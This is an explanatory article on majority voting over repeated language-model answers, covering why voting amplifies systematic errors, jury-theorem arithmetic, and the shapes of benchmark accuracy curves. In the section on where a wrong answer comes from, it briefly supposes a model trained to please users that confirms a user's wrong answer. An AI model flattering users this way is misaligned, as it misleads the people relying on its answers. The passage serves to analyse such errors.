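# When majority voting over a language model's answers stops helping: what it shows about systematic error

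## Majority voting over repeated answers, and two kinds of error

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most systems pick each token partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. In majority voting, a program asks the model the same question many times and returns the most common answer. Google, for instance, took a vote over 32 responses per question when it tested its Gemini Ultra model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

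Voting usually raises accuracy. On hard questions the gain levels off, and extra votes can lower accuracy, as Chen, Davis and colleagues found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024). Random error is then no longer the main problem. On some questions, the model's most common answer is wrong. The model may have learned something false in training, or training may have rewarded the wrong thing. The answer may also be marked wrong only because of a misprint in the answer key.

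### Why one question gets several answers

At each step the model computes a score for every token it could write next, and a separate procedure, called decoding, uses the scores to choose one. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring token, which here is a. Sampling draws a token at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of a, b and c are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes a more likely, giving roughly 88%, 12% and 0.2%, while raising it to 2 makes the probabilities more even, at 55%, 33% and 12%.

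A single unlikely token early in an answer can change everything after it, because each later token depends on the ones before it. According to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), temperature changes only how aggressively decoding explores the options, not the model's knowledge.

A sample is one complete answer drawn this way, and K is the number of samples per question. For a fixed model, exact prompt and decoding setting, each possible final answer has some probability of being produced. These probabilities form the answer distribution for that question, and the most probable answer is the mode. The answer distribution can't be observed directly, only estimated from the answer frequencies among the K samples.

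### Self-consistency on one small sum

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard form of the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, sample several responses, and take the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

In one of their examples, a cyclist called Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

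Three invented samples bring the total to five. One repeats the greedy answer's mistake and gives 40. Another finds the second stop at mile 45 and gives that as the answer, and the last adds 20 and 15 to get 35. There are two votes for 25 and one each for 40, 45 and 35, so the vote returns 25.

The winner has two votes of five. Strictly that is a plurality, but in the literature "majority vote" means choosing the most frequent answer, whatever its share. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, here 40%. Coverage (also called pass@K) is the share of questions in a test for which at least one of the K samples is correct, and Henry's trip counts as covered. Coverage is never lower than the vote's accuracy on the same samples. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that a system can benefit from coverage only if something can recognise the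 correct sample, whereas a vote has to commit to one answer without knowing which sample is right. A voting curve plots the vote's accuracy against K, for one question or averaged over a benchmark.

Greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable answer. The probability of an answer such as 25 is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that end in it, and there may be many such chains, each improbable on its own. Greedy decoding follows a single chain, taking the most likely token at each step, and that chain can end in a different answer. Majority voting samples many chains and counts how often each answer appears, which estimates each answer's total probability.

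Wang and colleagues base the method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. For example, several correct ways of working out Henry's distance all give 25, while mistakes give different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the correct answer can therefore win the vote even if the model is right only 30% of the time, provided its wrong answers are diverse. The guide also lists steadily rising accuracy as a property of the method, which assumes that the wrong answers are diverse.

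The requirement that the correct answer be the most probable one is hard to meet on some kinds of question. If the only possible answers are yes and no, all wrong answers are the same, so the correct one needs more than half the probability. With four options, it needs more than a quarter, and usually a good deal more.

### Errors that scatter and errors that coincide

Suppose a second question asks for the average speed of a cyclist who climbs a hill at 10 miles an hour and rides back down the same road at 30. The correct answer is 15 miles an hour. If the road is 30 miles long, the climb takes three hours and the descent takes one, so the whole ride covers 60 miles in four hours. The tempting answer is 20, halfway between the two speeds, and many different chains can reach it by making the same mistake.

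The percentages in this table are invented, and chosen so that a single sample does equally well on both questions.

| | Henry's stops | The hill ride |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 25 (40%) | 15 (40%) |
| Wrong answers | 40 (25%), 45 (20%), 35 (15%) | 20 (50%), various others (10%) |
| Mode | 25 | 20 |
| Chance that one sample is right | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that at least one of five is right | 92% | 92% |
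| Result of a vote over very many samples | almost always right | almost always wrong |

On Henry's stops, the model's most common answer (the mode) is correct, and its mistakes are sampling noise that voting removes. On the hill ride, the mode itself is wrong. This is a systematic error, and drawing more samples from the same answer distribution cannot correct it. Voting over them makes the result worse, since a single sample has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer, 15, while a vote over a thousand samples has almost none. A backfire is a drop like this in a question's expected accuracy when a vote over many samples replaces a single sample. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier". The term fits because voting favors the most common answer whether or not it is correct.

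The two questions have the same share of correct samples, so they can't be distinguished from a log that records only "right" or "wrong" for each sample. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that, in general, predicting a vote also requires knowing which answers match each other. Agreement, which Wang and colleagues suggested using as a rough gauge of the model's uncertainty, can be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. On these figures, the wrong answer to the hill ride would win with 50% agreement, while the right answer to Henry's question would win with 40%.

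Whether an error is systematic depends on the prompt and sampling settings. Rewording the hill question or changing the temperature changes the distribution of answers, and may change its mode. A small vote can also get the mode wrong. Because 15 and 20 are only ten percentage points apart, five samples will often put 15 ahead, and when two answers are closer than that, even a few hundred samples may not show which is more likely.

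Statisticians have long described much the same contrast as variance and bias. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to a fixed model that answers the same task repeatedly. On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one specific wrong option, and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently. The paper also equates failures dominated by bias with "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". That claim needs a separate argument, because the hill ride fits the paper's description of bias and nothing about it so far involves an objective.

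### Where a wrong mode can come from

Suppose a model answers 20 to the hill ride question far more often than anything else. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) lists several reasons why every sample might repeat the same mistake, such as a memorised heuristic, a shared misconception or a preference for options in a certain position. Ding also warns that some test items are ambiguous or mislabelled. For the hill ride, there are six possibilities to distinguish.

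1. A false belief. The model treats it as true that the average speed over two equal distances lies halfway between the two speeds. If so, the falsehood should turn up wherever it matters, including tasks that never ask for an average. This is a belief error.
2. A wrong objective. The user has written "I make it 20, can you confirm?", and training has favoured answers that please users over answers that are correct. Remove the remark and the model answers 15. This is an objective error.
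3. A faulty reasoning habit. The word "average" next to two numbers sets off the routine of adding them and halving the sum. Asked directly, the same model correctly defines average speed as total distance over total time.
4. The wording, or the order of the options. Perhaps 20 stands in a position that the model favours whatever the content. Or the question has two readings, and the model has settled on the one its author did not intend.
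5. A wrong answer key. The model answers 15 every time, and the author of the test wrote down 20. The grader records a unanimous systematic error where there is none.
6. A vote that misses what the model could recognise. Shown 15 and 20 side by side, or told to check each against the length of the road, the model picks 15. The vote never gives it the chance. A cruder version of this lies in the counting: if the program treats "15", "15 mph" and "fifteen" as three answers, it can split a winning vote into three losing ones.

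These six explanations overlap. If a habit also affects how the model plans journeys and marks other people's solutions, it is hard to distinguish from a false belief, and there may be no sharp line between the two. An answer key can also be wrong on a question whose wording is unclear. Still, most of the six predict different results when someone rephrases the question, reorders the options, deletes a remark from the user, or corrects the key.

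Ambiguity can also make samples disagree when none of them is wrong. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) separates two such cases. The model may interpret an unclear question differently from one sample to the next, or the question may ask for a preference the model does not have, so that weak cues decide each answer. A count of disagreements would include both cases, though neither is an error.

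### What would count as a belief or an objective

The claim that the model believes the answer is 20, or that its objective is to agree with the user, is a hypothesis about how it behaves in other situations. Repeating one prompt a thousand times tests that hypothesis in only one situation.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a procedure. They begin from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. For each case, they give a model many differently framed requests, asking it to state a probability, make a decision, or take or refuse a bet at given odds. From some of the responses they infer a degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and then check how well it predicts the remaining responses. If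 it predicts them poorly, the responses don't support attributing a belief to the model. In the hill ride example, a model that believes the answer is 20 should mark a worked solution ending in 15 as wrong, and it should allow too little time when planning the ride.

Behaviour is one source of evidence, and researchers can also look inside. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss probes, small separate models that read a language model's internal activity and try to decode whether it registers a sentence as true. They propose four standards for such a signal, each a matter of degree:

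- accuracy on settled questions where the model ought to be right;
- coherence under negation, logical combination and rephrasing;
- uniformity, so that the same decoding works for cities and for arithmetic;
- use, meaning that the signal helps to determine what the model writes.

A probe needs to be accurate even when it is used to look for a false belief. A result indicating that the model represents 20 as true is evidence only if the probe has already distinguished true from false answers on questions where there is little doubt about what the model believes.

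Graham and colleagues observe that attributing a goal or a persona to a model presupposes that the model holds it from one sample to the next. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that a disposition should reproduce across test items, framings and tasks. By that standard, a wrong answer that appears in 50% of samples, when the right answer appears in 40%, is a weak candidate for a firm belief. A unanimous answer is a better candidate, although option order could produce that too. Smolin and Wilder also ask whether the belief would belong to the model or to one run of it after a particular stretch of reasoning. Samples that reason separately might each form their own view.

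Objectives are harder to identify, because different combinations of beliefs and objectives can produce the same answer. A model that believes the answer is 20 and aims to be correct will say 20, and so will a model that believes it is 15 but aims to please a user who expects 20. With animals, one can usually assume the drives (food, safety, mating) and infer what the animal believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that for language models both beliefs and objectives are uncertain, which leaves any explanation of a single output badly underdetermined. The solution is to hold one fixed and vary the other. For example, a test can keep the hill and the speeds the same and change only what the user seems to want. If the answer follows the user, an objective error becomes the better explanation, and the evidence for it is stronger if a probe finds that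 the model represents 15 as true throughout.

Consistent failure alone is poor evidence of an agent's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which combines changed conditions with internal probes in this way, cautions that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability, whatever its goal. Some researchers doubt that there is any fact about goals to discover. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that attributing a goal measures only how well a formal description fits the system. Even if so, the attribution can be wrong, because a description that fits must predict which changes to the prompt will shift the answer from 20 to 15.

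## What more samples do to the answer on a single question

### Two possible answers

Take a yes-or-no question, and suppose that each sample is correct with probability q, independently of the others. Let K be odd, so that there are no ties. The vote is right when more than half of the samples are right, and its accuracy is the total probability of all the ways that can happen:

accuracy(K) = sum of C(K, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(K − j), for j from (K + 1)/2 up to K

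Here j is the number of correct samples, and C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the K samples. For three samples the sum has two terms, q³ for three correct samples and 3q²(1 − q) for exactly two. With q = 0.6, the sum is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785, with human voters in mind. If each voter is right more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and the best jury is a single person. At exactly one half, the size of the jury makes no difference.

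On a question like this, going from an odd number of samples to the next even number doesn't change accuracy. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows that four samples, with ties broken by a coin toss, are exactly as accurate as three. If one of the four is deleted at random, a majority remains a majority, and a two-two tie becomes a win for either side with equal probability, as it would with a coin toss.

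### What two extra samples change

How much accuracy do two more samples add? With K odd, one answer leads the other by one vote, or three, or five. Two new votes can't overturn a lead of three, so they matter only when the lead is a single vote. If the wrong answer leads by one, the result changes when both new samples are correct, which has probability q². If the correct answer leads by one, the result changes when both are wrong, with probability (1 − q)². Subtracting the losses from the rescues gives

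accuracy(K + 2) − accuracy(K) = C(K, (K + 1)/2) × [q(1 − q)]^((K + 1)/2) × (2q − 1)

For example, suppose q is 0.4 and the number of samples rises from three to five. After three samples, the wrong answer leads 2–1 in 43.2% of cases. The next two samples are both correct in 16% of those, which raises the majority vote's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. The correct answer leads 2–1 in 28.8% of cases, and the next two samples are both wrong in 36% of those, which lowers accuracy by 10.4 points. Overall, accuracy falls by about 3.5 points.

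The factor (2q − 1) sets the direction of the change and doesn't depend on K, so on a two-answer question the voting curve rises throughout, falls throughout or stays flat. The factor q(1 − q) sets how long the change goes on. It is largest when q is one half, and it is raised to a power that grows with K, so the steps shrink quickly when q is far from one half. Each step is smaller than the one before, as Liu also shows, and the ratio between successive steps approaches 4q(1 − q), which is 0.96 when q is 0.4 or 0.6 but only 0.19 when q is 0.05.

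| Chance that one sample is correct | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 0.4 | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The model in the bottom row is confidently wrong. A single sample is right only 5% of the time, and voting over three samples removes most of that accuracy. In the middle row, where the model is narrowly wrong, accuracy drops 11 points by K = 7, but the vote is still right about 15% of the time at K = 25 and about 2% of the time at K = 101.

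How much accuracy drops under voting is a poor guide to how consistently the model is wrong. Going from one sample to three lowers accuracy the most, by 9.6 points, when q is about 21%. If every sample is wrong, accuracy doesn't drop at all because it is already zero.

When q is close to one half, a majority vote needs many samples to be reliable. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, gives a number of samples that is always enough, ln(1/ε) / (2(q − ½)²), where ε is the acceptable chance of error. For a 1% chance of error, 58 samples are enough when q is 0.7, but the formula gives about 23,000 when q is 0.51. Liu points out that accuracy at small K is also a poor predictor of eventual accuracy for such questions, because a question with q slightly above one half and another with q slightly below have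 almost the same accuracy at any small K, yet as K grows the first reaches 100% and the second falls to zero.

### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes, as it did on Henry's stops.

Liu compares two questions with the same share of correct samples, say 40%. On the first question, the other 60% of samples all give the same wrong answer. On the second, they split evenly between two wrong answers. With three samples, the vote is right 35.2% of the time on the first question and 42.4% on the second. The difference comes entirely from cases where the three samples all give different answers, which happens 21.6% of the time on the second question. The correct answer wins a third of those ties. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches zero on the first question and 100% on the second.

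Answers often win the vote without a majority. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, for each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The vote was right on 45% of the problems, but the correct answer had more than half of the samples on only 20%, so more than half of the vote's successes were pluralities.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove that a large vote returns the mode, whatever the mode's share, and they show how fast this happens. Let δ be the gap in probability between the mode and the runner-up. To miss the mode, a vote has to contain some other answer that appears at least as often. Take one such rival and score each sample +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The average score is at least δ, and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) limits the chance that the total over K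 samples comes out at zero or below. Adding up that chance over all rivals gives

chance of missing the mode ≤ N × exp(−Kδ²/2)

where N is the number of possible answers. The chance of a miss falls exponentially in K, but the gap enters as a square, so halving it quadruples the samples required.

The proof requires N to be finite, which Wu and colleagues ensure by capping the length of an answer, but N can still be very large. With a million possible answers and a gap of ten points, the bound is uninformative until K reaches about 2,800. When the mode is correct, Mouzouni's bound of 2 × exp(−Kδ²/8) holds for any number of answers, even infinitely many. With the same ten-point gap, it becomes informative at about 550 samples.

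When the mode is wrong, the correct answer can win only if it gets at least as many votes as the mode, however the other votes are split. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* uses this to show that the accuracy of a vote among K samples is at most (1 − (√a − √b)²)^K, where a is the probability of the wrong mode and b that of the correct answer. On the hill ride question, where the wrong answer had 50% and the right one 40%, a vote among 1,000 samples is right less than 0.4% of the time.

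These are guarantees for the worst case, and they don't give a typical number of samples. For that, there is a rule of thumb from Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the paper that introduced Google's Minerva model. They put a margin of two standard errors around the observed share of each of the top two answers, and ask when the two ranges stop overlapping. This happens at roughly

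K = 4 / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two answers. By this estimate, 64 samples can separate answers that are 25 points apart. A gap of ten points takes 400 samples, and a gap of two points takes 10,000. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the estimate very rough, and it errs on the side of caution. On the hill ride, a direct calculation gives the vote a 95% chance of returning the mode at about 240 samples.

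Deciding when to stop takes extra samples. Mouzouni tested a rule that checks after every sample whether the mode is already certain enough, with a 5% chance of error overall. The rule can't stop before the 53rd sample, even if they all agree.

### One question that rises and then falls

The voting curve can change direction only when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 32%. The remaining 38% is spread over wrong answers so varied that none appears twice. Ties are broken at random.

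One sample is right 30% of the time. A vote over three samples is right 33.2% of the time, so voting helps here. The probability that at least two of the three are correct is 21.6%. The probability that exactly one is correct and the other two give different wrong answers is 34.9%. The correct answer wins a third of these three-way ties, which adds 11.6 percentage points.

It goes on helping for a while.

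| Samples (K) | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 33.2% |
| 5 | 41.7% |
| 11 | 46.6% |
| 100 | about 40% |
| 1,000 | about 21% |
| 10,000 | about 0.6% |

With more samples, the scattered answers stop winning almost at once, because an answer that never repeats loses to any answer that appears twice. Their wins go to both the correct answer and the rival. At K = 3, for instance, the rival's share of wins has also risen, from 32% to 36.1%. By K = 11 the scattered answers almost never win, which leaves the correct answer, given in 30% of samples, against the rival, given in 32%. Because those rates are so close, the correct answer's share of wins falls very slowly as more samples are added.

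Accuracy doesn't fall back to its starting value of 30% until K is about 425, which is more samples than most people use. Someone who tested this question with 100 samples would conclude that voting helps, which is true at that K but not once K passes about 425.

The example shows that a single question can produce a curve that rises and then falls, a shape usually explained by a mixture of easy and hard questions. It also qualifies the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that diverse errors let an answer that appears 30% of the time win. Here a single wrong answer that appears 32% of the time beats the correct one with enough samples, even though more than half of the errors are answers no two of which are the same.

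The result also depends on how a program handles ties and groups answers. If it marks every tie as wrong, accuracy at K = 3 is 21.6% instead of 33.2%, and voting appears to hurt. Grouping matters even more. Suppose that three of the 38 scattered points are really the correct answer in unusual notation. Merging them with the correct answer raises its share to 33%, ahead of the rival, and accuracy then approaches 100% instead of zero as the number of samples grows. Mouzouni points out that merging equivalent answers can reverse the winner in this way.

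### When variance helps

Removing random variation can make a result worse. In 2000 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published a version of the bias-variance decomposition for right-or-wrong scoring that explains why. It concerned models trained on different data sets, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated samples from one model.

Assume that the answer key is correct. The bias on a question is 0 if the mode is right and 1 if it is wrong. The variance, V, is the probability that a sample differs from the mode. The chance that one sample is wrong is then

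- V, if the mode is right;
- 1 − sV, if the mode is wrong, where s is the share of the non-modal samples that are correct.

Variance hurts when the mode is right, because every other answer is an error, but it helps when the mode is wrong, because only a different answer can be correct. With two possible answers, s is 1 because any sample that avoids the wrong answer must give the correct one.

The two cycling questions show both cases. On the question about Henry's stops, the mode is right and 60% of samples differ from it, so the error rate is 60%. On the hill ride question, the mode is wrong and half of the samples differ from it. Four-fifths of those are correct, so the error rate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, also 60%. A large vote brings V close to zero, which removes nearly all the errors on the first question but also nearly all the correct answers on the second.

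A sample that answers 15 to the hill ride is "lucky" only in the sense that the model was more likely to write something else. It may still have reached 15 by sound reasoning, dividing the total distance by the total time.

With squared error, variance always adds to the error, so averaging over more samples never does worse. This isn't true of votes scored only as right or wrong. Mouzouni does use squared error, but to measure how well the vote's result estimates the chance that a single sample is right. That chance is 40% on both cycling questions. A large vote puts it at 100% for Henry's stops and 0% for the hill ride, and more samples don't improve either estimate.

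### Whether the samples are independent

All these calculations assume independent samples. A common objection to Condorcet's theorem is that real jurors aren't independent, because they hear the same evidence and talk to one another. Samples from one model seem to have the same problem in an extreme form, since they all come from the same trained network.

The independence assumption requires only that, for a fixed model, prompt and decoding setting, knowing one sample's answer doesn't change the probabilities for the next one. Samples can share a misconception and still be independent, because the misconception lowers q, which the formulas already take into account. Similarly, tosses of a bent coin that lands tails 60% of the time are independent, even though the same bend affects all of them.

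Mouzouni considers the assumption sound when each sample is a separate call to an unchanging model, with no memory of earlier calls, and a fixed rule extracts the answer. Bay and Yearick checked it on the Llama model, using five separate sessions of 256 samples per problem. If something other than ordinary sampling noise affected all the samples in a session, a problem's success rate would vary more between sessions than expected by chance. They found hardly any extra variation, and the correlation between two samples of the same problem was about 0.0007. They tested one small model at one temperature, so the result may not hold for every system.

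For a fixed problem, whether one sample is correct is unrelated to whether the next one is. Pooling the problems can easily make the samples look dependent. When Bay and Yearick did this, two samples of the same problem had a correlation of about 0.40, almost all of it because some problems are easier than others. If one sample is correct, the problem is probably an easy one, so the next sample is likely to be correct too.

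Real dependence can still arise. A provider may update the model halfway through the sampling, or process requests in batches that affect one another. A second language model that groups the answers may do so inconsistently. For a correlation of ρ between samples, Mouzouni replaces K in the bounds with an effective number of samples:

effective K = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Mouzouni concludes that more samples still help to reveal the mode, but more slowly. That is too optimistic if the correlation ρ stays constant as K grows, because the effective number of independent samples then never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a vote of any size is equivalent to at most ten independent samples. Suppose a provider alternates between two versions of a model from day to day, and the mode is right for one version and wrong for the other. A thousand samples on Monday may agree on one answer and a thousand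 on Tuesday on another, and someone who sampled on only one of those days couldn't tell from the vote that the other answer exists.

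## What an accuracy curve for a whole benchmark can and cannot show

A benchmark's voting curve is an average over many questions, and extra samples raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others. With two possible answers, each question's curve only rises, only falls or stays flat. The average can still change direction because the curves rise and fall at different rates.

### A benchmark with two kinds of question

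Chen and colleagues explain the turn with a simple model in which every question has two possible answers. On a share α of the questions, which they call easy, one sample is correct with probability p₁, above one half. On the rest, which they call difficult, the probability is p₂, below one half. By their definition, an infinitely large vote gets a difficult question wrong, so a difficult question is one with a wrong mode.

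Take α = 0.6, p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4.

| Samples (K) | Easy questions | Difficult questions | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 21 | almost 100% | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| 101 | almost 100% | about 2% | about 61% |
| no limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly at first and then levels off, while accuracy on the difficult ones falls more slowly but keeps falling for much longer. Between five and seven samples, the easy questions add 0.9 points to the benchmark's accuracy and the difficult ones subtract 1.1. By K = 21, the whole benefit of voting is gone.

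Chen and colleagues give a formula for the peak:

best K = 2 × log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

Here it gives about 5.2, and the best odd K is the nearest odd number, 5. The peak comes at a larger K when more of the questions are easy. Raising α from 0.6 to 0.9 moves the peak to K = 11.

### Four possible shapes

The formula for the effect of two extra samples on one question also gives the effect on the mixture. Write m for (K + 1)/2. Then

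accuracy(K + 2) − accuracy(K) = C(K, m) × { α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]^m − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]^m }

The first term in the braces is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on difficult ones. The curve rises when the gain is larger. As K grows, the ratio of gain to loss changes by the same factor at every step, p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₂(1 − p₂)), so it can cross 1 at most once, and the curve can turn at most once.

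The sum p₁ + p₂ determines which way the ratio moves. If the sum is above 1, the difficult questions are closer to 50% than the easy ones, the factor is below 1, and the losses grow relative to the gains. If it is below 1, the gains grow relative to the losses. If it is exactly 1, the ratio stays constant and the curve never turns.

The starting point depends on α. Chen and colleagues define

t = 1 + p₂(1 − p₂)(½ − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁)(p₁ − ½)]

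and going from one sample to three raises accuracy exactly when α is above 1 − 1/t. Together the two conditions give four shapes.

| | α above 1 − 1/t | α below 1 − 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ + p₂ above 1 | rises, then falls | falls throughout |
| p₁ + p₂ below 1 | rises throughout | falls, then rises |

In the worked example, p₁ + p₂ is 1.25, t is about 1.54 and 1 − 1/t is about 0.35. The curve rises and then falls because α, at 0.6, is greater than 1 − 1/t and p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1.

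The theorem that Chen and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference links the conditions to the curve's shape differently. Under the theorem, when p₁ + p₂ is above 1, accuracy rises steadily if α is at least 1 − 1/t, as in the worked example, and rises then falls only if α is smaller. The preprint, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives the same conditions. The error is in the proof, which treats p₁(1 − p₁) as larger than p₂(1 − p₂) when p₁ + p₂ is above 1. It is actually smaller, at 0.1275 against 0.24 in the example.

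The paper's simulations agree with the table above. With success rates of 85% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, simulated accuracy rises and then falls. With rates of 85% and 10%, it rises steadily when 60% of the questions are easy, but dips first when only 40% are. The formula for the best K is correct, but the theorem applies it to the wrong range of α. On a curve that falls and then rises, the formula gives the worst K instead. For the mixture that dips, that K is 3.1. Accuracy there falls from 40.0% at K = 1 to 39.3% at K = 3, then climbs back towards 40%.

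Real benchmarks contain more than two kinds of question, so Chen and colleagues also propose fitting a curve to each question separately. The gap between a question's accuracy and its final value, 0% or 100%, shrinks as exp(−c₁K − c₂√K + c₃), with constants estimated from votes of a few sizes. Averaging the fitted curves predicts the benchmark's accuracy for votes of other sizes. The formula assumes that accuracy on each question either only rises or only falls as K grows. This is correct when there are two possible answers, but not always when there are more. If the most likely answer is wrong but only slightly more likely than the correct one, and the other errors are scattered over many answers, accuracy can rise for a while before it falls.

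### What cancels out of the curve

Liu works out every accuracy curve that a benchmark of two-answer questions can have. If one question has success rate q and another has 1 − q, voting raises accuracy on one by as much as it lowers accuracy on the other, at every K. Voting can therefore change the benchmark's average only through differences between the number of questions at q and the number at 1 − q.

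To record the imbalance, Liu groups the questions by r = q(1 − q), which is the same for q and 1 − q and is largest, at ¼, when q is one half. For each r, the "signed voting signature" is

ω(r) = sum of (share of questions) × (2q − 1), over the success rates q with q(1 − q) = r

Questions with a correct mode count as positive and questions with a wrong mode as negative. In the worked example, the easy questions contribute 0.6 × 0.7 = +0.42 at r = 0.1275, and the difficult ones 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08 at r = 0.24. The sum of the signature gives the accuracy of a single sample, ½(1 + 0.34) = 67%, and the later steps follow from

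accuracy(K + 2) − accuracy(K) = C(K, m) × sum of r^m × ω(r)

As m grows, the powers of r give increasing relative weight to the questions nearest 50%, so the small negative entry at 0.24 eventually outweighs the larger positive one at 0.1275. Liu proves that the complete curve and the signature determine each other, so they contain the same information.

Suppose a model has a 90% success rate on half of the questions and 10% on the other half. The entries at r = 0.09 are +0.4 and −0.4, which cancel, so accuracy is 50% at every K. A model that tosses a coin on every question has the same flat curve, as does one that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The first and third models have a wrong mode on half of the benchmark, while the coin-tossing model has no mode on any question.

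Cancellation can also hide how firmly a model is wrong. Liu describes two benchmarks whose success rates vary smoothly across questions. In one, the rates are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and in the other they are concentrated towards the middle. Their accuracy curves are identical, rising from 54.2% to 56.25%, and in both the model's most common answer is wrong on about 44% of the questions. But questions with a success rate under 10% make up 7.8% of the first benchmark and 3.0% of the second.

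A complete curve identifies the whole mix of two-answer questions when no success rate on the benchmark appears together with its mirror image, which is 100% minus that rate. The worked example meets this condition because it has questions at 85% and 40% but none at 15% or 60%, so no other mix of two-answer questions produces the same complete curve.

### What a limited number of samples can identify

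A real test stops at some number of samples per question, so it shows only the beginning of a curve that continues indefinitely. Liu illustrates how differently such curves can continue, using five benchmarks on which a single sample is right 75% of the time.

| Mix of success rates | K = 5 | Plateau | Share with a wrong mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter at 0%, the rest at 100% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
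| a third at 25%, the rest at 100% | 70.1% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 5/24 at 20%, 5/24 at 60%, the rest at 100% | 73.8% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| 30% at 40%, the rest at 90% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 25/49 at 51%, the rest at 100% | 75.4% | 100.0% | 0% |

The fourth benchmark has the best accuracy at K = 5 and the second-worst plateau. The first and last are less than half a point apart at K = 5, yet one has a wrong mode on a quarter of its questions and the other has none. The last curve climbs so slowly that it reaches only about 87% at K = 1,000.

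Liu shows that with J samples per question, an evaluator can determine the benchmark's accuracy at every odd K up to J. For larger K, there are always different mixes of questions that fit the same data but give different accuracies. Adding questions reduces the noise in the estimates but doesn't distinguish between these mixes. No finite set of points on the curve determines the plateau unless something else is known about the questions.

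A companion paper, Liu (2026), *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows how much uncertainty remains when each question is sampled twice. Liu derives the tightest possible limits on accuracy at any K from how often both answers are right, exactly one is, or neither is. A vote over three samples is certain to beat a single sample if exactly one of the two answers is right more than twice as often as neither is.

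The worked example passes this test. With two samples per question, exactly one would be right on 34.5% of the questions and neither on 15.75%. Given these frequencies, Liu's formulas put accuracy at K = 3 between 67.8% and 75.4%, so voting is guaranteed to improve on the single-sample accuracy of 67.0%. The same formulas put the plateau between 37% and 100%. An evaluator could correctly conclude that voting helps and still not know whether the model has a wrong mode on none of the questions or on more than half of them.

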